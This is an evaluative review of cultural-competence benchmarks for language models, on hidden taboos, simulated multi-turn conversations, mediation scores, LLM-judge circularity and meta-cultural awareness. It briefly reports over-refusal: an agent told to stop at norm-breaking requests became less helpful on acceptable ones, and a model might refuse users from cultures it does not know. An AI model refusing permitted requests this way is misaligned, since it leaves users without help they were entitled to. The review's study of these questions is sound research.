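Users seldom ask whether something is offensive, because they would first have to suspect a problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides cultural problems inside larger requests. Of its 5,500 test cases, 4,500 concern attempts to extract harmful information. The other 1,000 are cultural scenarios, five for each of 20 sensitivities in each of ten countries. In one set, a user in Türkiye asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. The model gets credit if it notices the problem with throwing away the bread.

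The score, called the Cultural Sensitivity Rate, is the share of relevant replies that recognise the hidden problem. It excludes replies that ignore the scenario or make no sense. Choi and colleagues also gave the models a short query for each sensitivity that was mainly about the offending act.

| Model | Short query | Hidden in a larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9% | 72.7% |
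| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% |
| Mean of ten leading models | 83.2% | 49.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 look equally knowledgeable on the short queries but very different on the long ones. Choi and colleagues caution that the two conditions also differ in length and task type, so distraction may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a quiz would not have shown this difference, and most users' requests are more like the long queries.

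The average was 69.5% for American scenarios and 37.7% for Indian ones. The scenarios for each country were in only one language, so the models may have been worse at India or at Hindi. The team also tested 27 models built for particular countries or languages. The best, South Korea's EXAONE, scored 30.0%, and eight scored zero. Many of these models are small, but training on the local language was not enough to make them detect local taboos.

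The benchmark's scenarios measure something close to what Dev and colleagues call sensing, which is recognizing when culture matters to a request. High scores are good evidence of that ability, and of knowledge that a model can use without a reminder. Despite the name of its score, the benchmark doesn't measure sensitivity in the sense of respectful framing, because the instructions for human scorers give credit for "any sign of recognizing" the problem. A reply that warned the user about Turkish superstitions would earn the same mark as one that explained why people value bread.

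Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues had tested something similar in 2024 with agents, models that carry out tasks by operating websites or other software. In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, a user might ask an agent to find a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. A clock is an unlucky gift there because of a phrase it calls to mind. The benchmark covers online shops and discussion forums, with 618 requests that violate a norm in one of 17 countries and 607 that don't.

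Qiu and colleagues scored whether the reply acknowledged the norm and, if it did, whether it guided the user towards something more suitable. As an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4 acknowledged the norm in 22.0% of the shopping cases. As a shopping agent, it did so in 5.4%, and it gave guidance in about a third of those, or fewer than 2% of the shopping cases. They suggest that agents pick out keywords for the task and overlook the rest of the request.

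When the prompt told the agent to stop at requests that break cultural norms and included two examples, GPT-4 acknowledged the norm more often, in 32.2% of the shopping cases. However, its rate of helpful replies to acceptable shopping requests fell from 91.1% to 71.6%. An evaluation that tested only the violations would have shown a clear improvement and missed this decline.

The models are now very old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it measures noticing a norm separately from acting on it. Neither score covers framing, so an agent that lectured the user on Chinese superstition and then suggested a blanket would get full marks on both.

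### Fitting the advice to the person

Varadarajan and colleagues went a step further and scored whether health advice accommodates the user's own norms. They created ten simulated users for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). Each user had 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot and then asked 52 questions taken from real health forums, for a total of 3,120 cases.

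The simulated users vary within each culture. Each user is randomly assigned to hold (+1) or reject (−1) each cultural value, and the average of the values behind a norm determines whether the user follows it. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions depends on two values, respect for authority and politeness. A user who holds both follows the norm, and a user who rejects both avoids it. A user who holds only one has an average of zero, so the scoring leaves the norm out. The earlier conversations convey these values and norms through the user's habits and tone, without stating where the user is from.

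GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7% when it saw the conversation history. Its avoid rate was only 4.4 percentage points lower, at 47.3%, when it saw just the health question, because generic advice rarely includes an Afghan or Nepali custom and so suits people who don't want one. The follow rate is more informative, since a model can hardly accommodate a custom by accident. It was 3.5% without the history and only 22.2% when the prompt listed the user's norms outright, so most of the failure has little to do with missing hints in the conversation.

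This makes CCBENCH a test of tailoring. A reply could meet the checklist's requirement to suggest involving the user's elders and still call the habit old-fashioned. CCBENCH isn't quite a test of competence under the three-level definition either, although its title uses the word, because the cues all come before the reply that the evaluators score, and the model never has to revise an assumption of its own.

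### Local colour

Raters may also credit a reply with cultural understanding because it mentions things associated with the culture. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in an audit of 89,253 outputs from 12 models. The models completed sentences and wrote stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. An automated system identified cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, croissants and the Moon Festival, and rated how relevant each was to the setting associated with each language.

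On average, the markers were most relevant to the setting of the language the model was writing in, which looks like cultural grounding. Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess the original language from a marker alone, where chance accuracy is 33.3%. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original markers, 72.1% after they were translated into English, and 55.8% after names were also replaced with a neutral word. About two thirds of its advantage over chance therefore came from wording and names.

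The masking probably removed too much to give a fair estimate of what remains. It covered events and works of art as well as people and places, so it could remove festivals, which are surely part of a culture, along with surnames. The markers also came from only 6.6% of the stories and news items. The audit doesn't establish that the models lacked cultural understanding, but it shows how much apparent grounding can come from very superficial signals. A story about a "Monsieur Léon" may read as French even if nothing else in it would need to change for a setting in Ohio.

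*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) describes a similar problem in teaching materials. Leading models adapted 60 English maths problems for speakers of seven languages, changing the surface details but keeping the structure. Some adaptations that looked local contained practices from another region or culture. Evaluators could check a reply like Answer B for this problem by replacing "Indian" with "Italian" and asking raters whether anything now sounds wrong. If nothing does, the reply was accepted more for its politeness than for its knowledge of Indian families.

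### Who decides what is appropriate

Every score for appropriateness depends on who sets the standard. Yerukola and colleagues recruited 268 raters from 51 countries to judge gestures in 85 countries, matching them by region, so at least 34 of those countries had no rater of their own. The scores depend just as much on how the ratings are combined. A gesture counts as offensive if three raters call it at least rude, or if a single rater calls it hateful. With this rule, an insult that only a minority of raters recognise can still count, but one rater can also overrule the other four.

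Choi and colleagues used two native speakers for each country and dropped any scenario that either considered invalid. All the annotators had lived in the country for at least 15 years and had a degree and expertise in a field such as law, linguistics or AI safety. Half were co-authors of the paper. Qiu and colleagues removed norms on which people within a country disagree significantly. Such filters make a test cleaner, but they also remove contested customs, which are the hardest to frame respectfully. Even after filtering, Choi and colleagues' annotator pairs agreed only moderately on how sensitive an issue was (weighted κ = 0.50, which penalises larger disagreements more).

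The intercultural experts Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend would probably notice the ranking in Answer A faster than most people, but Indian readers could better judge whether Answer B describes their families or sounds like a guidebook. Evaluators can use both groups if they report each group's results separately. If eight of ten experts passed an answer and only four of ten Indian readers did, the average of 60% would hide the disagreement between the groups, which is the most useful finding.

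Human raters are expensive, so most of these studies used LLM judges for most of the scoring. The judges' agreement with people varied widely depending on the question.

| Study | What the judge had to decide | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Whether a reply recognised the hidden problem | 87.6%, κ = 0.75 |
| Feng and colleagues | The main character's gender, if stated | κ = 0.72 to 0.86 |
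| Feng and colleagues | How relevant a marker is to a culture, from 1 to 7 | κ = 0.28 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Whether a reply acknowledged the norm | Correlation of 0.999 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Whether a reply guided the user | Correlation of 0.51 |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | Whether a reply accommodated the user's norms | 64% with one person, 62% with another |

These statistics aren't strictly comparable, and Qiu and colleagues checked only ten cases for each measure, so a correlation of 0.51 could easily be due to chance. Still, the judges seem to do well at finding something in a text and much worse at interpreting it. People find interpretation hard too. Feng and colleagues' human raters agreed on relevance with a kappa of only 0.38.

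Varadarajan and colleagues seem to overstate their judge's reliability when they consider it a robust stand-in for human opinion. Their two human annotators agreed 74% of the time. If everyone marked about 29% of the items as satisfied, which is GPT-5.2's overall rate with the conversation history, random marking would produce about 59% agreement. On that assumption, the judge was barely better than chance.

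Framing is a matter of interpretation, so evaluators should expect an LLM judge to struggle with it until they have checked. The judge may also miss the same problems as the model it scores. If both learned from text that treats leaving home at 18 as normal for adults, the judge may not flag the framing in Answer A. In CCBENCH, GPT-5.2 played the chatbot in the earlier conversations, wrote the checklists and marked the replies, and it was also one of the five models under test. It had the highest competency score of the five when given the conversations. It may have deserved that score, but a different judge would have made the result more convincing.

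Choi and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, more carefully. They compared it with judges from two other companies, and all agreed with people about equally well (κ between 0.71 and 0.77). They also simulated 1,000 sets of random judging errors, which left the ranking of models mostly unchanged. As they point out, the simulation can't rule out systematic bias, which is the main worry when the judge has the same cultural defaults as the model.

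LLM judges are still worth using, because no panel of people could read 89,253 outputs, and a judge can apply the same rubric to all of them. Feng and colleagues suggest that people should define the construct and calibrate the judge before it scores outputs at scale. For framing, the most useful check would be to have people from the culture read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, because any condescension it failed to detect will be among the passed replies.

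## Evidence from simulated conversations over several turns

People can't tell from a single reply how the model would respond if the user then gave it new information. A test of competence therefore needs at least two replies from the model, with a new cultural cue in between.

### The basic design

In the example of the user from Japan, the second reply is the draft the model writes after the user mentions the small office and the old friendship. Evaluators compare it with the first draft and might check whether it drops the stiff honorifics and keeps what was right, such as a plain admission of the mistake.

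Some first drafts will already have a relaxed tone. Those conversations can't show a revision, so evaluators should count them separately. A model may also relax its tone after any follow-up, regardless of its content. To detect this, evaluators can run the same conversation with a follow-up that has no cultural bearing, such as one saying that the mistake was in a spreadsheet.

Suppose 60 of 100 first drafts are stiff. The model relaxes 45 of them (75%) when told about the friendship, and 12 of the same 60 (20%) when told about the spreadsheet instead. The difference of 55 percentage points is a better estimate of adaptation than 75%. A third version, with all the facts in the opening message, would show whether a model that fails to revise its draft could have written a suitable one from the start.

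A conversation over several turns also needs follow-up messages. A fixed script gives every model the same cue, but it can't respond to what the model wrote. If the model's reply includes a question about how formal the office is, the script continues without answering it. Real people would answer it, but they are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a simulated user, a second language model given a persona, a goal and instructions about when to reveal each fact.

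### How CultureConverse works

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates people from ten East and Southeast Asian countries who ask an assistant for practical help. It crosses 58 identities, such as Tamil Hindus in Malaysia, with three age groups and two genders. It then combines the resulting 348 personas with 420 story outlines about subjects such as food, money and health.

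In one scenario, a young Singaporean woman is about to cook for a client from Kelantan, a Malaysian state where most people are Muslim. She has only a wok and a rice cooker, and she doesn't mention religion. The team built and ran each conversation in four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes the full scenario, using Wikipedia passages and, for some scenarios, a collection of 962 taboos. It separates what the assistant will see from what only the judge should know. For the dinner, the judge's part lists pork, alcohol and shared utensils as problems, and describes a good assistant as one that infers the guest's likely religion.
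2. GPT-5 mini divides the conversation into three to five stages, so that the cues come out gradually. The user first mentions Kelantan and the client's Malay form of address. Later she asks how to check his diet without bluntly asking whether he is Muslim.
3. GPT-5 mini plays the user. After each reply it decides whether the advice was relevant, new and specific enough to move on to the next stage.
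4. GPT-5 mini reads the whole conversation as the judge, with the hidden information in front of it.

The assistant under test sees only the messages. Tan and colleagues are less clear about whether the simulated user has access to the taboos. According to their table of who sees what, it does not, but elsewhere they write that it does. A simulated user with access to the taboos could accidentally hint at them, which would make the assistant's task easier.

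The judge scores helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5, and the quality score is the average of the three. The judge also records whether the assistant avoided every listed taboo and safety violation. This second measure is only partly cultural, because the safety violations include advice that would be bad in any country, such as advice to pay a bribe or falsify a document.

The team tested 18 models on 14,610 conversations each, half in English and half in the user's own language. The table shows eight of the models.

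| Model | Quality score | Free of violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.01 | 89.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 3.82 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.40 | 80.1% |
| Mistral Small | 3.25 | 68.4% |
| Mean of all 18 | 3.73 | 81.2% |

On average, nearly one conversation in five contained a violation. The models date from 2025 and 2026, and more than half are small or budget versions, so the figures probably understate what the strongest current systems can do.

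### What a score for the whole conversation leaves out

One low-scoring conversation shows why these results are hard to read as evidence of adaptation. A Christian woman in Malaysian Borneo had dinner with a neighbour who brought tuak, an alcoholic drink. She asks whether to return the favour by giving a jar of tuak or by hosting a lunch. The model recommends the jar because it matches what the neighbour did. The judge gave this conversation 1 for harmlessness and 2.67 overall, because alcohol might offend Muslims in a mixed village.

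The model's first suggestion seems fairly reasonable, since the neighbour evidently has no objection to tuak. Two messages later, the user asks which wording would suit "mixed neighbours". A competent model might have taken this as a cue to ask whether everyone there drinks, but this one only picked the most neutral thank-you note. The score of 2.67 covers both the defensible first answer and the missed cue, and it would have been much the same if the model had made the mistake at any other point.

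Many conversations also reveal the most important cue too early to test whether an assistant revises its answers. The woman cooking dinner names Kelantan in her opening message, so the best assistants will leave out pork from the start and have nothing to correct. Under the three-level definition, that skill counts as tailoring a first reply rather than revising it.

The design also does little to reward asking questions. Tan and colleagues write that gradual disclosure requires the assistant to draw out missing details, but their instructions for writing the stages allow at most one pass condition per stage to depend on the assistant asking a question, on the grounds that most assistants answer directly.

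Another of their results suggests that cultural inference accounts for only a small part of the quality score, and that differences between models on that score come largely from something else. To produce training data, the team ran GPT-5 mini in a guided mode, with the user's identity, the success criteria and the taboos in its prompt. This raised its quality score by only 0.13 and its rate of violation-free conversations by 5.5 percentage points, though a weaker model might gain more from the same guidance.

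Evaluators could use the same conversations to get closer to measuring adaptation. The team gave the simulated user one of 40 styles at each turn, including revealing a complicating detail, correcting a wrong assumption and mentioning a cultural norm. If each conversation has about three user messages after the first, these three styles should appear roughly 3,300 times per model. Scoring the replies just before and just after those messages would come much closer to the basic design than giving the whole conversation a single score.

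### One model in four roles

GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the conversations, and it also ranked first among the models tested. Evaluators call this problem circularity. The judge may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own, and the hidden criteria may reflect assumptions shared by the model under test, because the same model wrote them. Other GPT-5 models ranked second and third. However, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored 3.64, slightly below average, so the judge doesn't rate every OpenAI model highly.

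GPT-5 mini's lead depends heavily on its honesty score, which was 4.60 against an average of 3.73. The judge's prompt for honesty contains the user's identity and the conversation but no list of facts, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, and a model that learned the same things will rarely seem wrong. If the quality score covered only helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5 mini would still come first, but its lead over Qwen 3.6, the best model from another company, would shrink from 0.46 to 0.16.

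The realism ratings show a similar pattern. Every model faced the same scenarios, but the judge rated them most plausible when a GPT-5 model was the assistant. Tan and colleagues suggest that weak assistants distort a conversation by losing track of the user's situation. That may well be right, but the judge could also rate writing from its own model family as more plausible, and these ratings can't separate the two explanations.

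The team anticipated the objection about circularity and answered it in two ways. First, they had 42 people from the relevant countries rate 1,250 conversations, with three ratings for each. The judge was within one point of the average human rating 90.1% of the time, while pairs of people were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Second, they compared 11 possible judges and all 165 combinations of three, and found that GPT-5 mini agreed with people more than any other single model did.

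These checks are more thorough than most, but they can't show whether the judge favors GPT-5 mini more than people do, which is the main concern. All 1,250 conversations came from the guided mode, in which GPT-5 mini was the assistant, so the human raters never saw a competitor's reply. The comparison of judges used the same conversations and has the same limitation. Guided conversations also contain fewer violations than ordinary ones, so there are fewer chances to test whether the judge catches them.

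The agreement figures also make the judge look better than it is. The average of three people's scores is easier to match than one person's score, because averaging removes some individual quirks. A judge that gave every conversation a 4 would be within one point of any human average from 3 to 5. The judge was 0.13 points stricter than people overall but 0.17 points more lenient on harmlessness, the component that covers taboos.

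If the judge consistently prefers one family of models, averaging over 14,610 conversations won't remove that bias. Testing for it would require people to rate ordinary conversations from several models, and judges from other companies to rank all 18 models. Tan and colleagues consider the judge adequate for comparing models overall, but not a replacement for experts on what is culturally correct.

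### Training on simulated conversations

The team also tested whether training on the conversations could improve a model. They selected 27,860 guided conversations with perfect scores and used them to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and SEA-LION-v4-8B, which is built for Southeast Asia. The quality scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09 points.

For Llama in English, the whole gain came from helpfulness, which rose by 0.36 while honesty and harmlessness fell slightly. On seven sets of multiple-choice questions about culture, accuracy rose by 0.88 percentage points for Llama and 0.52 for SEA-LION. On classifying offensive or unsafe text, the gains were 2.49 points for Llama and 0.80 for SEA-LION. Tan and colleagues call the gains modest and treat them as proof of feasibility, which is fair. The gains are weaker evidence about culture, because the component that covers taboos barely changed for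 Llama. A developer who trained a model on such data would need to test the model's replies to new cues separately.

### Whether a model can change how people talk

Simulated conversations can also measure one kind of effectiveness, a quality the three-level definition largely leaves out, by tracking what happens after the model speaks. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models step into arguments between two simulated people from different countries and scored how each argument developed.

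Lee and colleagues took their scenarios from the SocialCC benchmark, which bases them on differences in the World Values Survey. GPT-4o-mini played both characters in each conversation. At a chosen turn, an instruction made one of them express denial, defence or minimisation, Bennett's three ethnocentric stages. The model under test then wrote one message as a mediator, and the two characters continued talking. The full set has 1,661 conversations, of which Lee and colleagues kept 158 for testing.

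In one simulated conversation, Kelly from the United States and Omar from Mongolia are choosing a present for a friend. Kelly wants champagne, and Omar wants a cashmere scarf, which would reflect his traditions and make his parents proud. After several rounds, Omar declares, as instructed, that he sees no meaningful differences and that it's "all the same" in the end. A mediator then asks each of them what their present means to them. Omar still prefers the scarf, but he now explains what it stands for in his culture, and the team classifies this as acceptance.

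### Two ways to score the change

GPT-4o-mini also estimated how likely each turn was to express each of Bennett's six stages. Lee and colleagues numbered the stages from 0 (denial) to 5 (integration) and calculated two scores from these estimates.

The trajectory score uses the most likely stage at each turn. Progress at a turn is the number of stages gained since the intervention, and the score is the area under the progress curve, with the length of the remaining conversation set to 1. Here are two made-up speakers who both start in defence (stage 1) and end in acceptance (stage 3):

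| Turn | Speaker A | Progress | Speaker B | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Defence | 0 | Defence | 0 |
| 1 | Minimisation | 1 | Defence | 0 |
| 2 | Acceptance | 2 | Defence | 0 |
| 3 | Acceptance | 2 | Defence | 0 |
| 4 | Acceptance | 2 | Acceptance | 2 |

Each step covers a quarter of the time, so its area is a quarter of the average of the progress at its start and end. The areas add up to ¼ × (0.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2) = 1.5 for Speaker A and ¼ × (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 0.25 for Speaker B. Comparing only the first and last stages would give the two interventions equal scores, but the trajectory score is higher for the one that worked sooner and lasted.

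The second score, a signed Wasserstein distance, also picks up changes too small to alter the most likely stage:

W = ± Σ |F_before(i) − F_after(i)|

F(i) is the probability that the speaker is at stage i or lower, and the sum runs over stages 0 to 4. The sign is positive if the average stage went up. Suppose the estimate is 90% defence and 10% minimisation before the intervention, and 60% and 40% afterwards. The most likely stage is still defence, so the trajectory score stays at 0. F changes only at stage 1, where it falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so W is +0.3.

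Both scores count every step up the scale as an improvement, which is a problem in Omar's case. When nobody mediates, he stops claiming that everything is the same and insists angrily on his scarf, which moves him from denial to defence. Lee and colleagues describe the conversation as getting worse, but their numbering puts defence one stage above denial, so Omar's score improves. Bennett did intend the stages as a developmental sequence, in which people first fail to notice a difference and later notice and resent it. That sequence makes sense over years of training, but it is an odd way to score a short argument.

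The labels are moderately reliable. People accepted 72.6% of the labels for the first three stages, though only 57.9% of those for denial, which is easy to confuse with minimisation. When people compared pairs of mediations, their judgement of which was better matched the two scores in 72% of cases.

The trajectory score also correlated with human ratings at 0.64 when raters were asked a question that quoted the definition of acceptance. The correlation was fairly low, at 0.37, when raters were simply asked whether the mediator had helped the two understand each other. Helping them understand each other is closer to what most people would want from a mediator.

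### When to step in

In a separate task, Lee and colleagues gave six models ten-turn conversations and asked at which turn a mediator should intervene. The right answer was always between turns 3 and 8, so random guesses within that range would be right 16.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guesses among all ten turns. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
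|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 5.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% | 18.2% |

Lee and colleagues say the models' direct answers scored below 33% and barely beat chance, but their table shows two models above 33% and three at about twice chance. The results are still poor, and five of the six models usually chose a turn that was too early. The team attributes this to a tendency to pick early turns regardless of what people are saying. After training on the other conversations, three of the models chose the right turn more than 90% of the time.

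"Too early" may be the wrong description, though. Kelly and Omar disagree about the present by turn 2 and about their parents by turn 4, but the answer key lists turn 8 because that is where the instruction took effect. A human mediator could sensibly have stepped in at turn 4. The task measures whether a model can find where the script introduced stock phrases of denial or defence. A model can learn to do this almost perfectly, as the training results show, without becoming a better judge of when an argument needs help.

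The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the accuracy figures are best read as describing models that are now about two years old.

### The claim that models know how to mediate

When the models mediated at the correct turn, their trajectory scores ranged from 0.68 to 1.44. With written guidance for the relevant stage, the range was 0.74 to 1.54. GPT-4o-mini's own guided messages, which served as a reference, averaged 1.64. The results table has no row for conversations without a mediator, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the mediators caused, since simulated people may calm down on their own. Lee and colleagues attribute fairly high scores to this kind of natural drift in conversations where a model had stepped in before the conflict began.

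They argue that the models fell short because they failed to use knowledge they already had. To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, on three of the open models. Without the guidance, a probe could identify which of the three stages the speaker was in about 95% of the time before the model began its message. By the end of the message, accuracy in the model's final layer had fallen to 83%. With the guidance in the prompt, it stayed at about 99%.

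The pattern resembles what Miao and colleagues found with units of measurement. But the probes support a narrower claim than Lee and colleagues make. They show that the models register which kind of conflict is going on, and stock phrases such as "live and let live" make that easy. They didn't test for the separate knowledge of what to say to someone in denial. The 99% is also unsurprising, because the stage-specific guidance reveals the answer.

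The guidance raised the trajectory scores by between 0.03 and 0.20. For Gemma-2-9B, it completely restored the internal signal but did not measurably change the results. The guidance should have helped more if the models already knew how to mediate and only needed a reminder, so at least some of them may not know how.

### What the mediation scores measure

GPT-4o-mini wrote, performed and labelled these conversations, so circularity is a concern here too. Lee and colleagues addressed it more directly than the CultureConverse team did. They replaced the mediator and the simulated speakers with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the labeller with a Qwen model, in seven of the eight possible combinations. The average trajectory score stayed between 0.71 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't peculiar to one model's labels, although all the speakers are still simulated. The team acknowledges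 that a real person in Omar's position might agree politely just to end the discussion.

Of about 30,000 labelled turns in the simulated conversations, only 23 expressed adaptation in Bennett's sense and none expressed integration. Lee and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, since people seldom reach the highest stages in a single exchange. In practice, a successful conversation was one that reached acceptance, which Nejadgholi and colleagues class as framing rather than adaptation.

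More importantly, the stages describe the simulated speakers, not the model under test, which sends a single message and never has to revise it. A high score would be evidence that a model can write a message that leads other people to talk more respectfully about a difference. That ability could be very useful in a school or an online forum, but the score wouldn't show whether the model itself would drop a mistaken assumption about Omar.

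### Other tests with conversations in them

Other projects cited in discussions of adaptation vary widely in how much of it they observe. Nunchi-Bench (2025) is named after the Korean word for reading a situation from subtle signs. It contains questions about Korean superstitions, some about facts and others about what to advise or how to interpret an incident. Each question stands alone, so the benchmark tests knowledge and its use in a first reply, but not how a model adapts to later messages from a user.

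*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer. Its framework concerns how style, such as directness, should vary with the situation, the relationship and the culture. According to Tan and colleagues, the accompanying benchmark has 48 conversations from eight countries and 240 candidate replies, from which a model has to choose. This tests whether a model can recognise a reply that fits a conversation in progress. It doesn't test revision, because the model has no earlier reply of its own to correct. Recognising a good reply is also usually easier than writing one.

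A system may also be built to adapt without anyone testing whether it does. In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a method that represents the user's culture as a weighted mixture of country profiles instead of assigning a fixed one. The method adjusts the weights after each message and blends the mixture with the style of that message. It raised the overall score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 3.56 to 3.80 on a general test of social interaction, and the team also tested it on emotions in different languages. Neither test introduces a cultural cue and checks what changes in the next reply, so the gains could come from other parts of the method, such as its memory of what the other person believes and wants.

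*NormGenesis* (2025), a framework for generating conversations in English, Chinese and Korean, provides the most suitable material. In some of its conversations, a speaker breaks a social norm, notices and makes amends, which is the behaviour a test of competence should look for. But the generator writes both sides according to a plan, so a successful repair only shows that it followed the plan. An evaluator could cut such a conversation off just after the other person reacts to the mistake, and have the model under test write the next message as the person who made it. Comparing this reply with the model's reply to a matching version, in which the other person isn't offended, would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the model responds to the reaction or just apologises every time.

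## Evidence on cultures a model does not know

A benchmark can only cover the cultures its makers thought to include, so Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that testing cultures one by one will never be enough. They treat any group with its own way of life as a culture, including Indonesian men and dog lovers in Albuquerque. There are practically endless groups of this kind, most of them rare in training text, and their customs keep changing. Anyone who belongs to many groups almost certainly belongs to at least one that models represent poorly.

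Saha and colleagues want models to have meta-cultural competence, the ability to notice that an answer varies by culture and find out what information they are missing, even when the culture is unfamiliar. In *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, Saha points out that people manage without knowing everything about every culture.

### The octopus

The argument rests on a thought experiment adapted from one by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two pairs of friends are shipwrecked, and each pair is split between island A and island B. The friends in each pair talk by telegraph and have their own history and style. A very clever octopus that knows nothing about life on land listens in on the cable until it can predict everyone's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of the people on island B.

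Another shipwreck strands a third pair, and the newcomer on island A asks for their friend. The octopus has never heard these two talk. Saha and colleagues consider four strategies:

- Say that the friend isn't there. A chatbot that did this would be refusing to serve people from cultures it doesn't know.
- Reply in the style of the people it already knows. The newcomer would soon find their friend incoherent. Saha and colleagues compare this to language models, which make things up more often about under-represented cultures.
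- Reconnect the cable at fixed times to listen and learn. This resembles retraining a model on selected cultural data, and it fails whenever newcomers arrive between sessions.
- Notice that the pattern is new, keep the conversation going, and listen until it has learned enough to reply.

They favour noticing and then learning. But the analogy is awkward because the octopus keeps talking to hide its ignorance, while a good assistant would admit it. The octopus also learns by listening to the real friend. A chatbot often has only the user to learn from, which works if the user is describing their own office in Japan. But someone going to their first funeral in a partner's village is asking because they don't know the customs, so the chatbot can't learn the customs from them.

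A model that relies on asking users may also be unfair, because Nepali users would have to explain things that American users never have to. Saha and colleagues call it short-sighted to rely on adding knowledge instead, because that won't scale. They are probably right about very small groups, but developers can easily learn more about Nepal and should do so.

### Two parts, in the model and in the system

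Saha and colleagues divide meta-cultural competence into two parts, drawing on the linguist Farzad Sharifian's account of intercultural communication between people. One is variational awareness, the ability to represent the possible answers to a cultural question and estimate roughly how common each one is. The model itself has to acquire this ability in training.

Explication and negotiation means telling the user what the system understands and where its knowledge may have gaps, then getting the missing information with as little effort from the user as possible. Saha and colleagues treat this as a property of the whole system because it depends on how users and software interact. It goes further than scoping in Dev and colleagues' framework, since a system may correctly identify the culture a request concerns and still lack enough information about it.

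*CulSTAR* (2026) shows how developers might build this. At each turn, its agent answers, asks a clarifying question or calls one of four tools, two of which look up cultural norms and taboos. It also stores what it learns about the user's culture for later turns. Such a system could help the funeral guest, who can't supply the missing facts. Testing the underlying model alone would show very little about the whole system.

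### Measuring variational awareness

About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. Asked which side people drive on, a model should be uncertain until the question names a country. Saha and colleagues measure the uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability the model gives to answer d. With two possible answers, H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers them equally likely. For the true split between countries it is 0.92. The score for variational awareness is the average fall in entropy when the question names a country:

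Δ = average over countries of [H(no country named) − H(country named)]

Here are two made-up models:

| | No country named | Kenya named | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% right, 40% left (H = 0.97) | 5% right, 95% left (H = 0.29) | +0.68 |
| Model B | 95% right, 5% left (H = 0.29) | 30% right, 70% left (H = 0.88) | −0.59 |

Both models favour the correct answer for Kenya, so they would score the same on a quiz. But Model B treats driving on the right as normal everywhere and becomes less certain when given the user's location.

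Saha and colleagues score only the direction of the change, because matching the exact entropies would require the model to know each country's customs. A model that is sure Kenyans drive on the right therefore scores as well as one that is sure they drive on the left. Similarly, "most countries drive on the left" has the same entropy as the correct statement.

More seriously, the measure can reward stereotyping. A country's law fixes which side people drive on, but families differ in whether adults live with their parents. On value questions about ten countries, Pothugunta and Lalor found that models often showed either no cohesive consensus within a country or far too much. A model that shows too much consensus would give very confident answers about all Indian families as soon as a question mentioned India, which would raise its Δ. Evaluators should therefore use the measure only for customs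 that are uniform within a country, or compare the model's uncertainty with actual disagreement among people there.

### A demonstration on Llama

Saha and colleagues tried the measure on questions from *GeoMLAMA* (2022). To build that benchmark, annotators from China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States listed things that exist everywhere but differ between cultures, such as the colour of a wedding dress. They avoided local terms such as festival names. The questions suit the measure well because most still make sense when no country is named.

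Saha and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, on 25 questions. They asked each question once for every country and once without naming a country. They told the model to answer in one word, then recorded the probability it gave each option.

| | China | India | Iran | Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Δ | −0.023 | −0.049 | −0.293 | −0.114 | +0.094 |
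| Standard deviation of Δ | 0.494 | 0.528 | 0.605 | 0.665 | 0.427 |
| Questions where entropy fell | 40% | 48% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Correct answers | 44% | 44% | 44% | 48% | 36% |

The average is negative for four of the five countries, so naming the country made the model slightly less certain. However, with 25 questions, the standard error of each average is a fifth of the standard deviation, and only Iran's average is more than two standard errors from zero. Entropy fell for fewer than half of the questions for every country, so the safer conclusion is that naming a country didn't reliably reduce the model's uncertainty.

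Saha and colleagues also report little correlation between variational awareness and accuracy. The United States had the highest Δ and the fewest correct answers. Five countries are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but the result does not support using a knowledge score as a substitute for Δ.

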